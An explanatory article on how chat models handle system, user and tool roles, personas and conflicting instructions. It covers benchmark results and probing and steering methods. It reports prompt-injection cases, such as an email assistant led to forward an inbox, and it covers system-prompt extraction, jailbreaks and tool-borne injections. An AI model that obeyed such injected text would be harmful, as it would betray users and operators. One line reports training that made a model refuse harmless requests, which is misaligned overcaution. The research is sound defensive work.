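# How language models represent personas, roles and types of instruction conflict

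## How a chat model receives roles, personas and conflicting instructions

A chat model is a large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that a developer has trained to answer people in conversation. It reads standing instructions from the company behind a product, requests from the user, and search results or files from software tools. It answers in the voice of some character, usually a helpful assistant, and sometimes receives two instructions that no single reply can satisfy. Researchers have begun to study whether these models distinguish between such sources, characters and conflicts in the numbers they compute, and whether that explains which instruction a model follows.

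For example, a company might set up a chatbot with the system message "You are a pirate captain. Answer only in English." A user might then write, "Tell me about the sea, in French." The model can play a pirate in either language, but it cannot obey both language instructions.

### One stream of tokens

A language model receives the company's instructions and the user's messages as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A piece of formatting code, the chat template, builds that sequence by writing the messages one after another. It puts special tokens around each message to mark its role, which is the labelled source of the text (system, user, assistant or tool). In the pirate case, the sequence opens with a marker for a system message, followed by the pirate line and the English rule, then a marker for the user's turn and the request for French. It ends with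 a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

The role markers are tokens like any others. The standard design doesn't give priority to text that follows a system marker, so any priority that text has comes from training. Templates also differ between models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the template of Google's Gemma-3-27B has no system role and puts the system text in the user's turn. For that model, the English rule and the French request both appear under the user label.

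### What happens to a token inside the model

The model first replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in much of this research, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, 32 in this model. In each layer, attention first moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then mixes information from them in proportion to the weights. A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Both steps add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer.

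After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token, appends it and starts again. The first word of the reply therefore depends on the vector at the position just before it. Attention in each of the 32 layers can carry information about the pirate persona, the English rule and the French request to that position, so it is a good place to look for how the model represents them. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, recorded the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream at this position.

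A direction is a vector in activation space along which some property varies. For example, when instructions conflict over which language to use, prompts that the model will answer in English might lie further along a direction than prompts it will answer in French. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read such a property from activations. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs, often by adding a direction to them, to change the output. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but finding out whether the model uses it requires an intervention such as steering.

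### Role, persona, user persona and conflict type

The prompt sets each text's role, regardless of how the model interprets the text. The English rule has the system role and the French request has the user role.

The persona is the character that the model plays while answering, here a pirate captain. Without the pirate line, the persona would be the default Assistant character that training produced. People mix up role and persona partly because a pirate is a "role" in ordinary English, and partly because developers usually set the persona in the system message. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) puts a persona or a description of the deployment into every system prompt in its test, next to the rule under test. But the English rule would still have the system role without the pirate line.

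The user persona is the model's internal picture of the person it is talking to. Someone who asks for French might be a native speaker, a student or a tourist, and the model can pick up clues from their spelling, stray remarks or the request itself.

Conflicts can be sorted into types by the source of authority or by content. The pirate case is a system-against-user conflict when sorted by authority, and a conflict over language, as opposed to length or format, when sorted by content. Suppose the user's message had instead contained both lines, "The CEO wants English. The intern wants French." The conflict would still be over language, but it would be between ranks in a company, and both lines would have the user role. A conflict's type is also separate from its outcome, which is whether the reply obeys the instruction for English, the one for French, or neither because it mixes the two.

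The literature uses these terms inconsistently. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three small models medical questions with wrong hints attributed to "personas" of varying expertise. These personas are the claimed sources of the hints, not roles the model plays, so in the terms used here the experiment varies the source of authority.

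An experimenter can change each of the four while leaving the others nearly unchanged. Swapping the pirate for a librarian changes the persona, and moving the English rule into the user's message changes the rule's role. If the user mentions growing up in Lyon, the user persona may shift. Replacing the two language instructions with conflicting instructions about word count changes the type of conflict, as classified by content.

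### The instruction hierarchy

The usual way to resolve conflicting instructions is to rank them by source, as *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposed. The paper aimed to prevent attacks such as one in which an email assistant opens a message that tells it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and it does so. The paper compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Its ranking put system messages first, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and then tool outputs.

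Low-ranked instructions still count. If a company deploys a car-sales bot and a customer asks for Spanish, the bot should switch to Spanish, because no higher-ranked instruction forbids it. The same goes for French unless the system message rules it out. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) defines the active instructions as all those in the conversation except any that conflict with an instruction of higher privilege. In the pirate case, the pirate persona, the English rule and the request to hear about the sea all remain active, and only "in French" is dropped.

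Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to behave this way with two kinds of synthetic data. For compatible instructions, they split a compound request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to answer the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed. Defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Robustness to jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, rose by more than 30% even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. The training also made the model refuse some harmless requests.

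The ranking has since gained a level. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order as system, developer, user, tool. The system and developer levels separate OpenAI's own policies from those of the companies that build on its models. In the paper's example, a developer tells a model acting as a maths tutor not to give away answers, and a student begs for just the answer.

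### Weak obedience to the system message

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in early 2025) tested whether six models follow the hierarchy in practice. The researchers combined 100 everyday writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory instructions, which concerned language (English only against French only), capital letters, word count, sentence count, keyword use and keyword frequency. They put each instruction of a pair in the system message in turn, with the other in the user message, which made 1,200 prompts. They also added versions with longer, more realistic wording. No reply can satisfy both instructions in a pair, so a program could check which one the model had obeyed.

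When given one instruction at a time, the models complied in 74.8 to 90.8% of replies. When instructions conflicted, the share of replies that followed only the system message averaged from 9.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, to 45.8% for GPT-4o-mini. Larger models did little or no better, with Llama-3.1-70B at 16.4% compared with 10.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, and GPT-4o slightly below GPT-4o-mini. Few replies mentioned the contradiction. Llama-3.1-70B mentioned it most often, in 20.3% of replies.

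The content of the instructions also affected which one the models followed. When both instructions were in the user message with no ranking between them, all six models tended to choose lowercase over capitals and ten or more sentences over fewer than five. In the English-French conflict, Qwen2.5-7B always followed the user's instruction.

Geng and colleagues then tested social rank instead of the system role. They put both instructions in one user message and attributed them to a CEO and an intern, to a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or to a majority and a minority of experts. The figures below are the percentage of replies that obeyed the higher-ranked instruction, counting only replies that obeyed exactly one.

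| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

In every model, every social cue had a stronger effect than the system role. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is because models learn about social rank from the vast amount of text in their first stage of training, but learn the system and user roles later and less deeply.

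The numbers support a somewhat weaker conclusion. In the social test, each instruction carried each label and appeared in each position equally often, so a model whose choices did not depend on the labels would score about 50%. Qwen's 54.0% for the CEO is barely above that, and Claude's scores for the CEO and for *Nature* are below it. Only majority opinion clearly influenced all three models. The system-against-user test had no such balance, since the system message always came before the user's instruction. Some of the gap between the first column and the rest may be an effect of order.

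Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested these factors separately. They kept the wording of each instruction fixed and varied its position, the role that carried it and whether a text label named its source, across 14 open-weight models and almost 1.9 million replies. Order mattered a great deal. When two conflicting lines shared a message, the first won in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either one; when they were in separate messages, it won in 23 to 63%. In every Qwen model tested, an operator's line in the system message, which came first, lost most of its conflicts with later lines. In gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, it won most of them when the model acted at all. In tasks where the model had to choose a tool or a file to write, a policy in the real system message won less often than the same words in a labelled user message, in every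 model, by 6 to 49 percentage points. Order therefore explains part of the weakness that Geng and colleagues saw, but the system role itself did not help these models either.

The models could apply a ranking when the prompt stated it. In the extended 2025 version of their paper, Geng and colleagues numbered the two constraints and stated which took precedence. Obedience in Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.2% to 75.8%. Qwen2.5-7B obeyed more often when this guidance was in the user message (53.7%) than when it was in the system message (38.7%), which is evidence against the model giving system text special priority.

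### Newer models

The strongest models now do much better. McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations in 2026. On average, the models kept to the system message's rule despite a conflicting user request in 84.6% of cases. GPT 5.4 scored 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1% and the open-weight Qwen 3 235B 60.4%. The test differs from the one in *Control Illusion* and is in some ways easier, because a refusal can count as a pass and some of the system messages warn the model against attempts to override them. On a matched set of scenarios where the system message stated its rule plainly, the average was 78.3%. Models resisted instructions hidden in tool outputs less often, in 69.6% of cases on average, and Qwen 3 235B did so in 5.4%. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol follows the same pattern. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains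 and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks through chat, and more often when the attack came through tools.

Training accounts for some of the gain. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts that a program could grade, and the model's average over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Written reasoning also helps. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran et al., 2025) tested Qwen3.6-35B on a set of conflicts, and the model scored 42.9% without reasoning and 71.1% with it. A reminder that the system prompt takes precedence raised the score to 91.0%.

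Most research on internal activations, however, uses small open models such as Llama-3.1-8B, because outside researchers can read their activations and run them cheaply. These models are also among the worst at following the system message, so findings about their activations may not apply to GPT 5.4.

A model can also do well on one test of conflicting instructions and badly on another. Gemma-4-31B followed the system's rule in 95.6% of the conflicts tested by McCauley and colleagues. Kariyappa and Suh, at NVIDIA, gave the same model a system message asking for English only and, later in the conversation, a request for French. It followed the system message 61.7% of the time when one ordinary exchange separated the two instructions, but never when eight did. Yet when asked directly, it could tell with near-perfect accuracy whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction.

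Gemma can evidently identify the conflict when asked about it, but this doesn't show whether its activations represent the conflict while it is writing the French reply. Zeng looked for such signals in Llama-3.1-8B, adding new prompts to those from *Control Illusion* for a total of 120,000. The search involves three questions. The first is whether the English rule, the French request, the pirate persona and the kind of conflict each leave a distinct trace in the activations. The second is whether these traces affect the model's choice of language or merely accompany a choice that other computations determine. The third is whether measuring them on one set of conflicts makes it possible to predict how the pirate will respond to an untested request.

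## What it means for a model to keep two things in separate subspaces

Researchers often say that a model keeps two properties in separate subspaces. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions, so one direction gives a line and two give a plane. The phrase "separate subspaces" can stand for any of four claims, which the table lists for the chatbot's persona (pirate or default Assistant) and the language of its reply (English or French).

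| Claim | In the pirate case | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | A probe can tell from the activations whether the reply will be in English or French | Accuracy on new prompts, above what surface features alone would give |
| Distinct directions | The persona direction and the language direction point different ways | The angle between them, compared with the angle between two estimates of the same property |
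| Failed transfer | The language probe cannot tell pirates from Assistants | A test of each probe on the other property's labels |
| Independent control | Adding the persona direction changes the voice but not the language | Steering, with both properties measured afterwards |

The claims get stronger down the table, but a stronger claim can hold when a weaker one fails. Suppose the pirates in the training prompts mostly answered in French. A language probe might then rely partly on the pirate voice and so also detect pirates, even if changing the persona never changed the language. In that case, the claim of independent control would hold even though the claim of failed transfer did not.

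### Finding a direction

The usual methods start from activations at one layer and one token position, sorted into two classes. For conflicts, class 1 might contain prompts where the model went on to obey the system message, and class 0 those where it obeyed the user. The simplest direction is the difference between the class means:

Δ = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two classes. To use a direction w as a probe, a researcher computes the score w·h for each activation h by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The probe assigns activations with scores above some threshold to class 1.

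The mean difference takes no account of the spread within each class. If individual prompts scatter widely along Δ, many will land on the wrong side of the threshold even though the averages are far apart. The covariance-corrected direction, also known as Fisher's linear discriminant, allows for this:

w = Σ⁻¹Δ

The matrix Σ is the within-class covariance, which records how much each coordinate varies inside a class and how pairs of coordinates vary together. Multiplying the mean difference Δ by the inverse of Σ puts less weight on directions that vary a lot within a class. As Sadeghi and Becker explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), no other score separates the classes better if both are Gaussian with the same covariance. Σ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions. The usual remedy is to add a constant λ along its diagonal, which gives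 w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ, where I is the identity matrix. A very large λ makes w point in nearly the same direction as Δ, while a small one applies nearly the full correction.

Logistic regression instead fits a probability directly:

P(class 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Fitting finds the weights w and the offset b that make the training labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and unlimited data, w is parallel to Σ⁻¹Δ. With fewer examples than dimensions, w can point in a different direction. A weak penalty pushes it towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the nearest examples of the two classes, and a very strong penalty pushes it towards the mean difference.

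Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels. Its first component is the unit vector v that maximises vᵀCv, the variance of all the activations along v, where C is their overall covariance. Each further component maximises the remaining variance while staying perpendicular to the earlier ones. Researchers use the subspace spanned by the top few components to summarise many activations or directions.

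The standard way to compare two directions is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Two subspaces can have several angles between them, called principal angles. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of V are the same for the other, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles. The largest cosine belongs to the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. It is 1 if the subspaces share a direction and 0 if every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other.

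Additive steering has the formula:

h' = h + αv

Steering adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the model's activations at one layer. This changes the score of any linear probe at that layer by α(w·v), where w is the probe's weight vector, so the score doesn't change if v is perpendicular to w.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation has only two coordinates and belongs to one of two equally common classes. Within each class, the activations are Gaussian and the coordinates are uncorrelated. The first coordinate has a variance of 16, perhaps because it changes with the topic of the prompt, and the second has a variance of 0.25. The class means differ by (2, 1).

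The average scores along the mean difference (2, 1) are 2×2 + 1×1 = 5 apart. The standard deviation of the scores is √(2²×16 + 1²×0.25), or about 8.0. A threshold halfway between the classes is 0.31 standard deviations from each mean, so the probe classifies about 62% of examples correctly.

The covariance-corrected direction is (2/16, 1/0.25) = (0.125, 4). Along it, the means are 4.25 apart and the standard deviation is about 2.06, so the threshold lies 1.03 standard deviations from each mean. Accuracy rises to about 85%. The cosine between the two directions is about 0.47, an angle of 62 degrees. Both directions came from the same labels and concern one property, so it would be wrong to take that angle as a sign of two separate properties.

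PCA does worse here. Its first component lies almost exactly along the noisy first coordinate. It captures 97% of the variance but classifies only 60% of examples correctly, and its cosine with the covariance-corrected direction is 0.06.

The corrected direction is a better probe than (2, 1), but it works less well as a steering vector. Adding (2, 1) to every activation in class 0 moves the class's centre onto the centre of class 1. A step of the same length along the corrected direction overshoots on the second coordinate and puts the centre about 2.5 standard deviations beyond that of class 1, where few real activations lie.

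The corrected direction is a filter, which gives the best weights for reading the property, while the mean difference is the pattern that the property produces in the activations. Multiplying the filter by the covariance recovers the pattern: (16×0.125, 0.25×4) = (2, 1). Haufe and colleagues worked out this relation for brain imaging in 2014. The brain-imaging study *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it because a classifier's weights depend on correlations among its inputs and do not directly show where a signal comes from.

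### Three methods, three directions

The same effect is stronger in real activations. Balp-Straffon and colleagues took activations from Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the prompt and labelled them by whether the reply obeyed the system or the user. They found a direction with each of the three labelled methods. All three directions separated the outcomes well above chance, but they were only weakly aligned with each other. The figures are absolute cosines averaged over layers.

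| Pair of methods | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference and covariance-corrected | 0.022 | 0.052 | 0.031 |
| Mean difference and logistic regression | 0.069 | 0.111 | 0.049 |
| Covariance-corrected and logistic regression | 0.296 | 0.334 | 0.367 |

The covariance correction alone can produce cosines this low. If the largest variance within a class is r times the smallest, the cosine between Δ and Σ⁻¹Δ can fall as low as 2√r/(r + 1). In the two-dimensional example, r is 64 and the minimum is about 0.25. With thousands of dimensions, r can be very large, and if r is a million the minimum is about 0.002.

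The choice of λ probably matters too. Balp-Straffon and colleagues set it to 0.000001. Sadeghi and Becker used the same Llama model with different texts and measured an average within-class variance of about 0.01 per dimension. Their probes worked best with λ near that value, and across their three models, the cosine between these probes and the mean difference was 0.25 to 0.46. So the 0.022 may partly result from a λ too small to restrain the correction much.

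The methods sometimes agree. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) found that logistic regression and the mean difference gave closely aligned directions for honesty and compassion at every layer. They averaged activations over each whole response, which removes much of the variation between tokens, and used only 50 training scenarios per trait. Both choices could make the methods agree more closely.

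Two papers may report different directions for the same property only because they used different methods. A comparison between two properties should use the same method and settings for both.

### Why a low cosine is weak evidence

Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, their cosine averages zero and typically has a size of about 1/√d. For the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, that is 1/64, or about 0.016, an angle of about 89 degrees. A cosine of 0.02 between a persona direction and a language direction is therefore close to what two random vectors would give. A cosine of 0.296 is about 19 times the typical random size, which shows that the two directions share something.

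The baseline should be higher for subspaces than for single directions because there are more pairs of directions to choose from. The largest cosine between directions in two random ten-dimensional subspaces of the same space is typically about 0.09.

Random vectors are only a rough guide, since real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Splitting the prompts into two halves and estimating each direction separately in each half is more informative. If the two persona directions have a cosine of 0.95 with each other and 0.05 with the language direction, the properties have different directions. If the two persona directions have a cosine of only 0.1, the estimates are too noisy to show whether the properties have different directions.

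### The linear representation hypothesis

Searching for directions makes sense only if models represent properties as directions, which is the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three versions of it, using English and French as an example. In the subspace version, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "roi" is parallel to the difference for other English-French pairs. In the measurement version, a linear probe gives the probability that the output will be in French. In the intervention version, adding a vector switches the output from English to French and changes nothing else.

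Park and colleagues linked these versions mathematically at the model's last layer. There, the score of each word y is λ·γ(y), where λ is now the final activation and γ(y) is a vector that belongs to the word. The log odds of "roi" over "king" are then

λ·(γ(roi) − γ(king))

If the differences for all English-French pairs are parallel, their common direction acts as an ideal probe for French because it leaves out properties that merely correlate with French in the data. An ordinary probe trained on French texts that are mostly about men could also pick up gender.

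Adding a steering vector v to λ changes the log odds of "roi" over "king" by v·(γ(roi) − γ(king)), and those of "queen" over "king" by v·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). To change the language but not the gender, v must have a positive dot product with the language difference and a dot product of zero with the gender difference. Independent control depends on the angle between the steering vector for one property and the probe for the other. The cosine between two probes, or between two steering vectors, doesn't measure that angle.

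Cosines also depend on the units of the coordinates. In the two-dimensional example, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation makes the means differ by (0.5, 2) and both variances equal 1. The mean difference and the corrected direction then coincide, so their cosine rises from 0.47 to 1, though the data contain the same information. Park and colleagues showed that training does not determine the units at the last layer. Any invertible matrix can be applied to the word vectors without changing any output probability, as long as a matching matrix is applied to the activations.

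They proposed a different measure of angle, the causal inner product, which replaces u·v with uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary. Under this measure, properties that can vary independently, such as language and gender, should be perpendicular, and the probe and the steering vector for a property should coincide. Tests on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters supported this. But Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that such perpendicularity appears almost everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect it. If so, finding it between two properties is little evidence of how the model treats them.

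*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of different claims. A probe's weights and a steering vector are both lists of 4,096 numbers, but they transform differently when the coordinates change, so comparing them by cosine similarity assumes a particular geometry. Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has definite coordinates and that angles in them are facts about that model, but they argue that such an angle describes only a single training run until someone finds it in others.

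A property can occupy more than one direction. Yao and colleagues cite research in which models represented the days of the week in a circle, which requires two dimensions. Personas may also need several dimensions, or even a curved surface.

### When a probe fails on another property

Testing whether probes transfer avoids some of these difficulties, because accuracy doesn't depend on a choice of angle. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained logistic regression probes on five kinds of moral scenario: deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality. They then tested each probe on all five kinds, in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The deontology probe worked partly on virtue scenarios in Llama-3.3-70B, while the commonsense probe came close to chance on justice. If the models had only one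 direction for good and bad, every probe should have worked about equally well on all five kinds.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have distinct but entangled ethical subspaces. Their later checks weaken this conclusion because they show that the probes rely partly on surface features of the benchmark's templates. A probe that had learned the typical wording of commonsense questions would also fail on justice questions, regardless of how the model represents ethics.

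A probe can also fail because of its threshold. Suppose all the justice scenarios score far higher than the commonsense ones. A threshold set on commonsense scenarios would put every justice scenario in the same class and get half of them right, even if the direction ranked them perfectly. The probe would also be confident in its errors, as Xu and colleagues' probes were. The usual way to avoid this problem is to measure the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which depends only on the ranking. It is the chance that a random example from class 1 scores higher than a random one from class 0.

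### Controls for probes

A linear probe shows that a property is decodable only if it is accurate on new examples. In 4,096 dimensions, it can perfectly fit almost any set of 4,097 training examples, whatever their labels. Shuffling the labels and retraining the probe tests whether the procedure leaks information. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did this three times, and accuracy fell to between 0.494 and 0.498, where 0.5 is chance.

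A shuffled-label test does not show what information a probe uses. If a model always follows the user when the system and user messages conflict over language, as Qwen2.5-7B did in *Control Illusion*, a probe could predict the outcome by detecting that the prompt concerns English and French, without detecting how the model resolves the conflict. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore trained a classifier without the activations, using only the pair of constraints, the style of each message, and which constraint was in the system message. It scored 0.800, so the evidence for an internal signal is the 17 points by which their best probe beat it.

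That baseline may still be too low. The classifier adds up the effects of its inputs and has no terms for their combinations. It therefore cannot express a rule such as "the model writes in lowercase whichever message asks for it", because the winning side depends on both the pair of constraints and their placement. Geng and colleagues found that models do have such preferences. A probe could get some of its advantage over the baseline by detecting which constraint was in the system message, and adding the combinations to the baseline would show how much.

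Another control keeps the text identical and changes only the label. To test whether a model represents roles, for example, a researcher can put "Answer only in English" in the system message of one prompt and the user's message of another. A probe that separates the two cases cannot be using the wording, but it could be using the position. Herbster and colleagues used a similar design to study honesty. Their paired system prompts differed only in a closing instruction, which told the model either to report a failure truthfully or to deflect questions about it. Because the resulting direction could partly encode the instruction rather than honesty, they also tested it in settings without that instruction.

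Testing on unseen categories shows how general a probe is. If a researcher splits prompts at random, the test set contains the same kinds of conflict as the training set, and a probe can succeed by learning a separate cue for each kind. Keeping whole categories out of training prevents that. On Qwen2.5-7B, Balp-Straffon and colleagues' probes averaged 0.68 accuracy within a category and 0.50 across categories. Accuracy for individual pairs of categories ranged from 0.39 to 0.60. A score well below 0.5 suggests that the direction still carries signal in the new category, but with its sign reversed.

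### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

The main objection to probing is that a probe may read information the model never uses, and none of these controls rule this out. To understand a request for French, a model has to represent that the request concerns French, so its activations will contain this information whether or not it affects which instruction the model follows. Decoding the outcome itself is not surprising either, because, as Balp-Straffon and colleagues note, a model that sometimes obeys the system and sometimes the user must encode the difference somewhere before it answers.

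Steering tests the objection more directly, but the best probe is often a poor steering vector. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found this for conflicts, and *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) gives a similar warning about probes that predict whether a model's reasoning will end in a correct answer. Sadeghi and Becker examined the problem systematically for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They varied λ to produce directions ranging from the covariance-corrected one to the mean difference, and tested each as a probe and as a steering vector. They compared the directions at steering strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally, so that no direction would seem more effective just because it disrupted the model more.

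The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering along directions near the best probe changed truthfulness only 21 to 64% as much as steering along the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two did 27 to 56% better. When the probes and the steering used the same texts, that gain disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third. The best steering direction still lay closer to the mean difference than the best probe did.

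A steering result also needs a baseline. Sadeghi and Becker steered the same models towards "unknown" on factual questions to make them admit ignorance. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, steering raised the share that became "I don't know" by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. Random vectors with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Since random vectors also change some answers, only the increase beyond theirs is evidence for an effect specific to the direction.

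Showing that two properties can be controlled independently requires measuring both. Under the condition that *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls causal selectivity, adding any amount of one property's vector must leave the probability of the other property unchanged. In the pirate case, a researcher would add the persona vector at several strengths, check that the voice changes, and count how many replies are in French. The researcher should also add the language vector and measure the voice, because one property may affect the other but not vice versa.

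Perpendicular directions don't guarantee that changing the persona will leave the language unchanged. The result of Park and colleagues holds at the last layer, where a simple product turns activations into word scores. Researchers usually steer in the middle of the model, and the later layers can mix the persona change with the language signal. Even at the last layer, the linear picture is approximate. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) found that activations with the same probe score can give different probabilities for the property being probed.

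Even if pushing activations along a direction changes the output, the model may not normally rely on that direction, since a large α can create activations that never occur on their own. Removing the direction helps test whether the model relies on it. For a unit vector v, this means computing h' = h − (v·h)v, which sets the activation's component along v to zero. Yao and colleagues describe how Arditi and colleagues used both tests in their 2024 study of refusal. Adding one mean-difference vector and removing its direction both had the expected effect on whether the models refused requests. If removing the language direction didn't change the pirate's choice between English and French, the model would not need that direction to choose, however accurately a probe could read it.

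## Whether models keep system, user and tool text apart

A model might answer the pirate prompt in French because its activations don't mark the English rule as system text, or because they do but later computations give that mark little weight. The reply is the same in both cases, so behavioural tests such as *Control Illusion* can't distinguish the two. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes to look for the mark in the activations.

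### How role probes work

Real conversations are poor training data for such a probe. User messages sit inside user tags (the chat template's role markers), but they also tend to contain questions and typos, so a probe could learn the writing style and ignore the tags.

Ye and colleagues ruled this out by keeping the text fixed. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each of 1,024 tokens, and wrapped every passage in five kinds of tag: system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning. Reasoning tags mark the working that some models write before an answer, which the researchers treat as a separate role.

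The researchers also had to control for position. In some templates the answer follows the reasoning within the assistant's turn, so a probe could identify assistant text by its distance from the reasoning marker. To prevent this, they put random filler of varying length in the reasoning slot before each assistant passage, and matching filler at the start of the sequences for the other roles. They kept only the activations of the passage's tokens, discarding those of the filler and the tags.

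At each layer, they then fitted a logistic regression with a separate w and b for each role, which gives the probability of role r as

P(r | h) = exp(w_r·h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s·h + b_s)

where the sum runs over all the roles. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role a token's "Userness", and they define Systemness, Toolness and so on in the same way. Their main results come from the middle layer of each model.

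A probe had to pass two checks to be accepted. It had to identify the tags around web passages it had not seen, and the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations. Passing the first check shows that the tokens inside a message carry information about the tag around them, because the classes differ only in the tag.

### Style against tags

The first test used a single conversation, in which gpt-oss-20b advised a beginner on growing tomatoes. The researchers used the probe to score the conversation with correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags. The figures are the average probability, in percent, that the probe gave to each text's original role.

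| Original role of the text | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85 | 83 | 85 |
| User | 74 | 75 | 82 |
| Assistant | 96 | 92 | 92 |

Removing the tags hardly changed the scores, even though the probe had learned only from differences between tags. The reasoning text scored just 2% for Userness even inside user tags.

After testing one conversation about tomatoes, Ye and colleagues repeated the test on 200 conversations and four models. They kept real users' messages and had each model write its own replies. They then wrapped each whole conversation in tool tags, as if it were a file or web page the model had opened. The table shows the results for the users' messages, in percent.

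| Model | Userness, user tags | Userness, tool tags | Toolness, user tags | Toolness, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 3.8 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 5.3 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 4.1 | 19.5 |

User text under tool tags still scored between 76 and 88% for Userness, which would have been close to zero if the tags alone had determined the scores. The models' own replies under tool tags scored higher still, at 85 to 98% for the assistant role. The pattern held from the early layers to the late ones.

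The tags still had some effect. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, average Userness was about 20 times average Toolness under user tags, but only 4 times under tool tags. Probabilities near 0 or 100% change little even when the underlying score w·h changes a lot, so the percentages understate the tags' effect. Ye and colleagues describe style as the dominant effect and the tags as weak offsets to it.

For system text, position had the effect that style had for the other roles. The researchers removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's default system message, correctly tagged, at token 100. Untagged text at the start of the prompt scored close to 100% for Systemness, and the score fell almost steadily from there. The real system message scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. This might help explain why models follow long system messages less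 reliably, since a rule written in English near the end would look less like system text. But gpt-oss-20b normally receives its system message at the start, so a system message at token 100 is unusual input. The researchers left other models to future work.

### One shared feature or two that overlap

Ye and colleagues conclude that the tag and the style feed a single internal feature, and that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the activations. Their evidence is that a probe trained only on tags also responds to style. In a footnote, they say that the two are the same "up to overlapping linear projections". This is a weaker claim, because two features can overlap on a probe without being the same feature.

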